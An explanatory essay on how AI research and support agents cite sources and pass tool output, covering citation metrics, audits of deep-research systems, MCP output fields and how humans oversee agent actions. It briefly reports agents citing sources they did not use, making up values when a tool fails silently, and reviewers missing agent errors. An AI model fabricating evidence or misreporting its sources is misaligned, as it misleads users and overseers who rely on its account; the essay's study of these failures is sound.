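Researchers usually measure citations by precision and recall. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Claims that need a citation but don't have one lower recall.

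Suppose the shop's agent gives this answer:

| Claim | Citation | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| "The shop accepts returns for 30 days." | Section 2 | Yes |
| "You received the kettle 31 days ago." | Order record | Yes |
| "Returns need a receipt." | Section 3 | No |
| "The shop can't refund the kettle." | None | No citation |

Two of the three citations support their claims, so precision is 67%. Two of the four claims have full support, so recall is 50%.

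Now suppose the agent removes the claim about receipts and cites section 2 and the order record for the refusal. A judge who read only the cited passages would accept all four citations and all three claims, so precision and recall would both be 100%. But the refusal would still be wrong, and a judge who read the whole policy would reject it after finding Annex B. The scores therefore depend on how much of the source the judge reads.

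Definitions of precision and recall also differ. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) counts a citation as precise if the passage supports some of the claim's key points. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses "citation accuracy" for what others call precision, but replaces recall with "citation thoroughness". Thoroughness is calculated by comparing every statement with every listed source, then finding the share of supporting pairs that the answer cites. In the paper's worked example, four of seven citations are accurate (57%), but there are ten supporting pairs, so thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. An answer can score poorly on thoroughness even if every claim has one good citation.

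### Whether the model used the source it cites

A citation can support a claim even if the model got the claim from somewhere else. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, states this, and then finds a document to cite. They call the citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful only if the document also influenced what the model wrote.

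They tested this with Command-R+, a model trained to answer questions from documents and cite them:

1. The model answered a question using five retrieved passages and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document.
3. They asked the question again with the altered document included.
4. They counted how often the model cited the altered document for the phrase.

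When the phrase was added to a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of the cases where the phrase appeared in the new answer. The figure was 57% for documents the model had considered relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

The paper's abstract describes this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the figure covers only planted phrases in one condition, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary citations. A phrase planted in a relevant document may also look like real support. The experiment tested only one model, which is now old.

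For the customer, support matters more than use. If section 2 limits her right to return the kettle, it makes little difference to her whether the agent read the rule or guessed it. The engineer has more reason to care about use, because an agent that relies on its memory of typical shop policies may keep telling customers "30 days" after the shop has changed the rule to 14. Wallat and colleagues write that if the relevant information in a cited document changes, the model should change its answer or rely on different evidence. The engineer could test this by editing the rule in a test copy of the policy and checking whether the answer changes.

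If the harness adds a link to the policy after the agent has answered from a tool's summary, the linked page may well support the answer, but the agent can't have used it. A replayable record would show that the agent never opened the page. However, even a complete record shows only which text the model received, not which parts of it affected the answer.

### Audits of cited answers

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) evaluated seven models on 800 medical questions, using about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Their method, SourceCheckup, uses a model to judge whether each source supports the statement. An earlier version agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. Depending on the model, their sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses. For GPT-4o with web search, about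 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one such statement.

Those two figures suggest that unsupported statements tend to appear in the same answers. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, only 49% of two-statement answers would be fully supported, and the share would be much lower for longer answers. Yet slightly more than half of GPT-4o's responses were fully supported. A reader who finds one unsupported statement therefore has good reason to distrust the rest of that answer.

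Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems in August 2025. Some questions were about controversial topics, and experts contributed others from their own fields. The researchers collected the answers with browser scripts, split them into statements, and used GPT-5 to judge whether each source supported each statement. The table shows the deep-research modes, which search at length and write reports, and GPT-5's ordinary web search.

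| System | Statements per answer | Citations that support their statement | Relevant statements with no support in any listed source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 141.6 | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 52.7 | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 30.1 | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 23.9 | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 34.9 | 31.4% | 58.9% |

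Citation precision isn't enough to make an answer checkable. More than half of Perplexity's citations were accurate, but it gave only one citation for every five statements, and the listed sources supported almost none of its relevant statements.

These figures are rough. The judge's verdicts correlated only 0.62 with human ones. About 15% of web addresses couldn't be read, often because of a paywall, so statements that relied on those pages may count as unsupported. The paper's text also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%.

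Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents. For each citation, they checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supported the facts in the claim. A model made the last two checks.

| Model | Link opened | Same topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
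| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who only opens the link and glances at the page would therefore miss most of the errors. Some of the failures are probably due to the strict test. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the model may not have meant it to support. They also counted a fact as unsupported if the judge was uncertain.

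Agents' citations supported their claims less often as the agents searched more. For GPT-5.4, citations supported claims 78.6% of the time with a limit of two tool calls, 45.9% with ten and 16.7% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6 fell more gradually, from 80.0% with two calls to 57.9% with 150. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, which would strengthen the case for shorter tool outputs. But agents that make more calls also have more sources to combine, so the experiment doesn't show that long outputs are the cause.

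Scores from different audits are hard to compare. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites another benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, well above most of the figures here.

### Finding the step that broke the citation

These audits measure finished answers. The systems differ in their models, search engines and instructions as well as in what their tools return, so readers can seldom tell from the results whether a summary caused an error. Hirsch and colleagues come closer to identifying the cause by tracing errors through three open-source research systems. In each system, search components pass text to researcher agents, which write notes, and a main agent then uses those notes to write the report.

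The researchers compared sampled sentences from each component with the text that component had received. They counted a sentence as a mistake if the input didn't support it, if it relied on uncited input, or if its own citations were missing or incomplete. For copied passages, they checked only whether important context was missing.

| What the component wrote | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
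|---|---|---|---|
| Passages copied from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Summary of one page | Not tested | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of several pages | 62.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Main agent's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Summaries of a single page were fairly reliable, even though MS-Agent wrote them with a small model, GPT-5 nano. This is encouraging for tools like WebFetch, which summarise one page at a time. But the test didn't measure omissions, so a summary that left out Annex B would pass. The judging model's verdict matched the human verdict on only 76% of 50 test sentences, all from AI-Q.

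Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the mistakes in AI-Q's final reports to the main agent rather than the search components. Most of these were citation errors, not false statements, and better tool output can't prevent the agent from losing a citation afterwards.

They then changed what AI-Q's main agent received. In one version, they replaced the researchers' notes with passages copied from the pages those notes cited. In another, they kept the notes and told the agent not to use information without a citation.

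| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Copied passages instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Notes, with the instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Neither change noticeably affected the reports' overall quality. The experiment used 50 questions, and the standard errors for recall are three to four points, so the five-point gains could be due to chance. The gain in precision from copied passages is somewhat more convincing. But adding one sentence to the prompt improved recall as much as replacing the notes did, and it is much easier to try. The researcher agents had also already selected the pages that the passages were copied from, so the experiment didn't test giving the main agent complete pages.

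### What people do with sources

A citation helps only if someone uses it. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study with doctors in the United States and the Netherlands, describes several ways they checked a model's answers. Some relied on their own knowledge or gut feeling, reread the answer, or challenged the model with more questions. Others looked at the references. One doctor used Perplexity because it showed its sources.

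The doctors said that checking references reassured them about the quality of the answer. They often judged whether the source and its methods were reliable, which is sensible for medical research but is a different check from comparing a claim with the cited passage. An answer can cite a respected journal for a claim that the journal doesn't support. In the refund example, the customer has good reason to trust the shop's own policy, which might make her less likely to question the refusal. Interviews can't show how often doctors open a source or how many errors they find, and doctors have expertise that most customers lack.

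Onweller and colleagues warn that working links to relevant pages may create a false sense of trust. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues make a similar point about long source lists. YouChat's deep-research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer but left about two thirds of them uncited. Readers can't tell which claims most of the sources support, even though the long list makes the research look thorough. Neither audit measured trust directly.

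### Whether raw data is too long to check

People who favour summaries can object, with some force, that preserving the original is pointless if nobody will read it. Hirsch and colleagues' human annotators needed about ten minutes to check one sentence against the text an agent had received. GPT-5's deep-research answers in the audit above had about 142 statements each. At ten minutes per statement, checking one answer would take almost 24 hours and cost more than $800 at the annotators' rate of $35 an hour.

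That estimate is probably too high for an answer with good citations, because the annotators had to look through all of an agent's input and choose between six verdicts. Someone with an exact passage next to each claim would have much less to read. This benefit comes from the citations rather than from raw output. A short summary with exact passages would let a customer check most of the answer in minutes, but she could hardly check it at all if she received a 12,000-token policy without citations.

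Software can also confirm that a link leads to a page the agent fetched, that a quotation appears in the source, and that each figure appears in text the agent read. Judging whether a passage supports a claim usually takes a person or another model, and models make mistakes at this. Automated checks sometimes fail for simpler reasons too. Tamang and colleagues first recorded one of READ's answers as citing the wrong part of the report. They discovered that the agent was right and their software was wrong only because they still had the original lines to read.

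Checking a sample of claims takes less work than checking them all, but it can miss errors. If two of an answer's 20 claims are unsupported, a person who checks five at random has a 45% chance of finding at least one. Checking ten raises the chance to 76%. Sampling therefore suits an engineer who reviews many answers better than a customer who has only one. It works best if the engineer starts with the claims that would do the most damage if false.

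None of this would reveal that the agent missed Annex B, since every claim about the 30-day rule may have a good citation. But the shop could show the customer the policy's outline and mark each section the agent opened. She would then see in a few seconds that the agent had skipped "Defective goods".

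## Who controls what the agent and the user see

The customer can't turn on a marked outline. The shop has to build it, with a harness that records what the agent opened. Control over tool output therefore involves three separate powers: choosing what the agent reads, seeing what it has read, and changing the settings. The table shows who holds each power in the refund example, where the shop is the operator, meaning the company that sets up an agent for other people to use.

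| Party | Chooses what the agent reads | Sees what it read | Changes the settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's author | Decides what the tool returns | Sees what the tool sent, but not what the harness passed on | For that tool |
| Harness's maker | Sets limits and decides which parts of an output reach the model | Only with access to the logs | Decides which settings exist |
| Operator | Picks the tools and documents | If it keeps logs | Within the harness's options |
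| Agent | Picks search terms and sections | Sees only what reached it | Can only request more |
| Customer | Only through what she writes | Usually sees just the final answer | No |

A developer who runs a coding agent on her own computer is both operator and user, so she can change many settings that a shop's customer can't.

### What MCP requires and what it only suggests

In MCP, a server offers the tools and a client, which is part of the harness, calls them. Its specification marks requirements with "MUST", recommendations with "SHOULD" and options with "MAY". In the July 2026 version, a server can put data and labels in several places.

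| Part of the output | What it holds | What the rules are |
|---|---|---|
| `content` | Text, images, audio or links | Each item can carry the labels below |
| `structuredContent` | Data that software can process, such as named fields | If the tool has declared a format, the server must follow it and the client should check it. The server should also repeat the data as text in `content` |
| Resource link | An address where the client can get a document | Optional |
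| `audience` label | "user", "assistant" (the model) or both | Optional hint |
| `priority` label | A number from 0 (entirely optional) to 1 (effectively required) | Optional hint |
| `_meta` | Additional information for the client or server | Mostly free-form, with some reserved names |

With these parts, one output can give the model and the user different things. The shop's tool could return this:

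```
"content": [
  { "type": "text",
    "text": "Returns: 30 days. Defective goods: 60 days.",
    "annotations": { "audience": ["assistant"] } },
  { "type": "resource_link",
    "uri": "shop://refund-policy",
    "name": "Refund policy",
    "annotations": { "audience": ["user"] } }
]
```

A client that followed the labels would give the model one line and show the customer a link to the whole policy. But Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) describes the labels only as hints that clients can use to filter or prioritise content, so a client that gave the model both items, or never showed the link, would still comply. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) likewise defines `_meta` only as a place to attach extra metadata.

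The recommendations on user control in the Model Context Protocol's specification for tools mostly concern what goes into a tool. Under the specification, a person should always be able to refuse a tool call. Clients should also show users the inputs before making a call, so that private data doesn't leak, and keep a log of tool use. The specification doesn't recommend showing users the output, so a shop's chat window could follow all of this advice without ever showing the customer what the agent had read.

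Any change to these rules will probably have to wait for the next version of the protocol, which is scheduled for 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026).

### How clients treat the same output

ChatGPT lets an outside company's app show its own panel inside a conversation, such as a map or a list of orders. According to OpenAI's *Reference*, the `content` and `structuredContent` fields reach the model and the panel, while the `_meta` field reaches only the panel. A shop could therefore give the model the relevant rule and show the user the whole policy in the panel, without using more of the model's context window.

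MCP Apps, a protocol extension for such panels, divides the data differently. The *MCP Apps Overview* (Model Context Protocol) assigns `content` to the model and `structuredContent` to the panel. *SEP-1865*, the extension's draft specification (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025), describes structured content as "not added to model context".

*Structured Content vs Content*, a survey of MCP clients, lists ten that forward only `content` to the model, including Gemini CLI, Cline and Zed. An answer in the forum thread *Why can the model see the structured content* describes the same behaviour in LangChain, which keeps the structured data for the developer's code.

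Two bug reports describe tool results that never reached the user or the model. GitLab's MCP server put its results in `content` and only page information in `structuredContent`. According to *MCP server*, Claude Code preferred the structured part, so a user who asked for a list of proposed code changes saw page information instead. In *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*, a user reports that Cursor gave the model an empty result, with no error, when a server had filled only the structured part. Both products may have changed since. Cursor's behaviour was more dangerous, because agents sometimes make up a value when a tool fails silently.

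These differences don't yet affect most tools. *MCP tool results · server-side field-emission survey* looked at the code of 22 popular servers and found that 18 used only `content`.

A tool's author also has little control over how the model retells the data. In *Control message after app tool call*, developers describe trying to set the message that ChatGPT shows after a tool call, but ChatGPT wrote its own summary of the structured data instead. The author has more control over the panel's wording, but only if the data reaches the panel. According to a Cursor bug report titled *MCP Apps*, Cursor removed `_meta` before passing results to the panel, while Claude Desktop and VS Code kept it. A refund policy sent in `_meta` would therefore appear in Claude Desktop and VS Code but not in Cursor.

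Panels can also cause the user and the agent to see different things later in the conversation. A panel can have buttons that call tools without involving the model. If the customer opened Annex B with one, the agent wouldn't see the text unless the panel passed it on. A panel can also add text to what the model reads in later turns, and Salomon and colleagues leave the client to decide whether to show the user that text.

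### Which settings people can change

The products described so far differ in who can change a default. The table adds three settings not mentioned earlier.

| Setting | Default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of command output in Claude Code | Limited | The user, up to a ceiling |
| Size at which Claude Code saves an MCP result to disk | One limit for every tool | The tool's author, up to 500,000 characters |
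| Web-page summaries in Claude Code | On for most pages | The prompt shapes the summary, and curl gets the original text |
| Filtering of web search results in Anthropic's newer search tool | On | The developer |
| Deletion of stored outputs in Strands Agents | After 20 rounds | The developer |
| Notices in Claude Code that a background script has finished | Hidden | The user, with verbose or transcript mode |
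| Summaries of Claude's thinking in Claude Code | Hidden | The user |
| When ChatGPT's connected apps ask for permission | Varies | The user, or the administrator for a company's defaults |

Tool authors and developers control most of the settings that affect what the agent reads. Users mainly control what appears on their screens and when the agent must ask them. So a user who wants to know what the agent read often depends on what the screen shows.

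### The dispute over Claude Code's file names

In early 2026, Anthropic changed this display in Claude Code so that, by default, it no longer named the files Claude was reading. Users complained on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. One wrote that they had often known from the file names when to interrupt and give Claude more context, which saved thousands of tokens. Another worked with several hundred library projects in one code base and needed to know if Claude started looking in the wrong one.

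Boris Cherny (bcherny) of the Claude Code team answered that Anthropic wanted "great defaults for the majority of users" and plenty of customisation for everyone else. Users who wanted the names could turn on verbose mode, but several found it showed far too much. Anthropic then removed Claude's full thinking and the output of subagents from verbose mode, but kept the file paths.

One user replied to Cherny that the new verbose mode wasn't the same as the old display, and that people who had wanted a truly verbose mode had now lost it. Another asked for at least an on-screen message explaining how to get the names back.

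Cherny gave a similar reason for hiding Claude's thinking, that most people don't look at it. Hiding it also makes Claude Code faster, because the software no longer has to summarise it. He stressed that this changed only the display, not how Claude reasons, and that users could opt out.

People who complain on a forum aren't a representative sample, and Anthropic may well be right about what most users look at. But a detail that people usually ignore can still be valuable when something goes wrong. File names also take up little room on the screen. In the PHREEQC experiments, a list of opened files would have shown that an agent had never read the simulator's report. Hiding file names therefore seems a poor choice, and hiding long passages of thinking a better one.

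### Approving an action on the agent's account of the data

Many harnesses ask a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. If the person sees only the agent's description of the data, she can check whether the action follows from the description, but not whether the description is accurate.

Suppose an employee of the shop has to approve every refusal. The screen shows "Refuse refund: day 31, returns accepted for 30 days." The arithmetic is correct and the rule is real, so she approves. She could catch a miscounted date this way, but not the missing annex. Showing the tool's inputs, as MCP recommends, doesn't necessarily help either, because an agent about to cancel the wrong Sophia Silva's flight would show a valid reservation number.

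The limit that Zhao and colleagues proved for safeguards also applies to the employee. She can overcome it only if she knows something that isn't on the screen, such as that the policy has an annex on defective goods. Human review has this advantage only when the employee is experienced.

The screen may also show information from the tool's author. In ChatGPT, the author labels whether each tool only reads data, can delete or overwrite something, or reaches the open internet. OpenAI notes that these labels only influence how ChatGPT presents the call to the user, so the tool's server still has to enforce its own rules. MCP requires clients to treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

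Users can set ChatGPT's connected apps to ask for permission every time, before making any change, or only before important changes (OpenAI, 2026). People may read each request more carefully when there are fewer, but the setting doesn't change how much of the data they see.

A better approval request would show what the agent had read. In an interview with Simon Willison, who writes about AI and programming, a member of the Claude Code team recalled reading every permission prompt carefully in the tool's early days. She often refused permission and asked whether Claude had checked a particular file first.

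*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes what such a request could contain. The paper traces each complaint that a user made later in a session back to the agent's decision that caused it. Annotators then describe the decision, its effect on the task, and the choice that the agent should have returned to the user. They also identify the smallest set of evidence that supports every factual claim in the description. The user's messages provide context but don't count as evidence.

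For the shop, the request might read: "The agent applied the 30-day rule without opening Annex B, 'Defective goods'. Should it refuse the refund or check the annex first?" The evidence would be the outline and the log of opened lines. However, this method finds only decisions that someone complained about, so it misses cases where the customer never learns of the annex and has no reason to complain.

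### Whether more detail helps people notice mistakes

Giving reviewers the agent's full log has had discouraging results in studies so far. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who saw a verbose display, which listed the agent's steps with summaries, missed small errors that had large effects.

The researchers then built an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but weren't meaningfully more accurate. The added confidence could be harmful because it may lead reviewers to approve mistakes more readily.

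*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reviews several studies. In one, four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's output. In another, seventeen developers said in interviews that they used spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews. In a third, which compared ways to oversee computer-using agents, the method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than how well they corrected them.

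*HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking web agents after they have finished, explains that when a product shows source pages and the agent's log separately, the user has to find the relevant passage and work out how it relates to what the agent did. The log of a shopping task may be full of repeated searches and page switches that contributed nothing to the answer. A user who watches the agent live can step in, but has to stay involved throughout.

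A simple formula shows the trade-off. If a share *v* of the agent's mistakes is visible on the screen, and a reviewer notices a share *d* of the visible ones, she catches *v* × *d* of them. More detail raises *v* but may lower *d*. With invented numbers:

| What the reviewer sees | Visible (*v*) | Noticed (*d*) | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's account only | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| The full log | 100% | 30% | 30% |
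| The account and a marked outline | 70% | 80% | 56% |

The full log does worst here, even though it omits nothing, but it can still be useful to other readers. An engineer who already knows that the kettle refund went wrong can search it for "Annex B" and find the mistake far more easily than an employee who approves fifty refusals a day. Being hard to read is therefore a reason to keep logs off the main screen, but not to delete them.

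### Keeping personal data from the model

Withholding data can be a risk to the user, but filtering gives her more control when the data includes things she may not want the model to read, such as her home address, medical notes or passwords. A tool that returns raw data can expose these, and text in the context window can end up in an answer, in a call to another company's tool, or in a log.

The street check described earlier is an example. It kept agents from revealing another customer's data because they never received that data.

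How well data is protected depends on where it is filtered. Data is safest if the server never sends it, and MCP requires servers to control access and sanitise their outputs. In ChatGPT, data in `_meta` reaches the app's panel but not the model. An `audience` label of "user" protects data only if the client follows the hint.

The structured part of an output is riskier because clients handle it differently. Suppose the shop's order tool puts "Delivered on 3 May" in `content` and the customer's full address in `structuredContent`, so that only the panel displays the address. This follows the guidance for MCP Apps, and the model wouldn't see the address in LangChain, but it would in ChatGPT. A developer who tested only one client might not notice the difference.

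Data can also travel without passing through the model. A November 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog describes a draft extension for files. The client asks the user for approval, gives the server the file's type and size, and then sends the file directly to its destination. If no user is present, approval depends on a policy set in advance. The post presents this as a way to handle large files, but it would also let an agent send a medical report without reading it. The user would have to trust that the right report was sent, since the model couldn't check.

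The same methods can work against the user. For example, a shop could filter Annex B out of its agent's copy of the policy. This differs from privacy protection in whose interest the filter serves and whether the user can learn that it exists. A tool that replaces a card number with "[card number removed]" shows the agent and any later reviewer that something is missing. If the tool deletes the line without leaving a marker, an engineer can't tell whether a privacy filter or a fault removed it.

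Privacy also limits logging. A complete record of what the agent read makes mistakes easier to trace, but it creates another copy of every address and medical note the agent saw. An operator can reduce the risk by recording which lines the agent opened instead of the lines themselves. This works for a refund policy if the shop keeps old versions, but less well for a live search, whose results may be different the next day.

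### Three possible defaults

Products can combine these choices in different ways, but most people will probably keep the default.

| Default | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Summary on the screen, original one click away | Quick to read, and checkable if the original is the text that the agent received | People may never click |
| Raw output on the screen | Hides nothing | Too long for most people, and may expose personal data |
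| A choice for each tool | Fits the display to the risk | Users have to know in advance which tools need it |

A summary with a link to the original suits the shop's customer best. She can read the answer in seconds and open the policy if she doubts it. But the link has to open the exact text that the agent received, with a list of what it didn't receive. This default applies only to what the customer sees on screen. The agent can still read the whole policy, so a short display isn't a reason to use a summarising tool.

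Raw output makes more sense for a developer testing a new tool, because she knows what the data should look like and needs to notice a missing field or an empty result. The GitLab problem, for example, is obvious to anyone who sees page information where a list should be.

Choosing between exact text and a summary for each tool resembles ChatGPT's permission settings, which users can set for all apps at once or for each one. The shop could show exact text for policies and contracts and a summary for news searches. It can make that choice better than its customers because it knows which documents have exceptions in an annex. The customer finds out which tool needed closer attention only after something has gone wrong, so a link that is always there helps her more than settings do.
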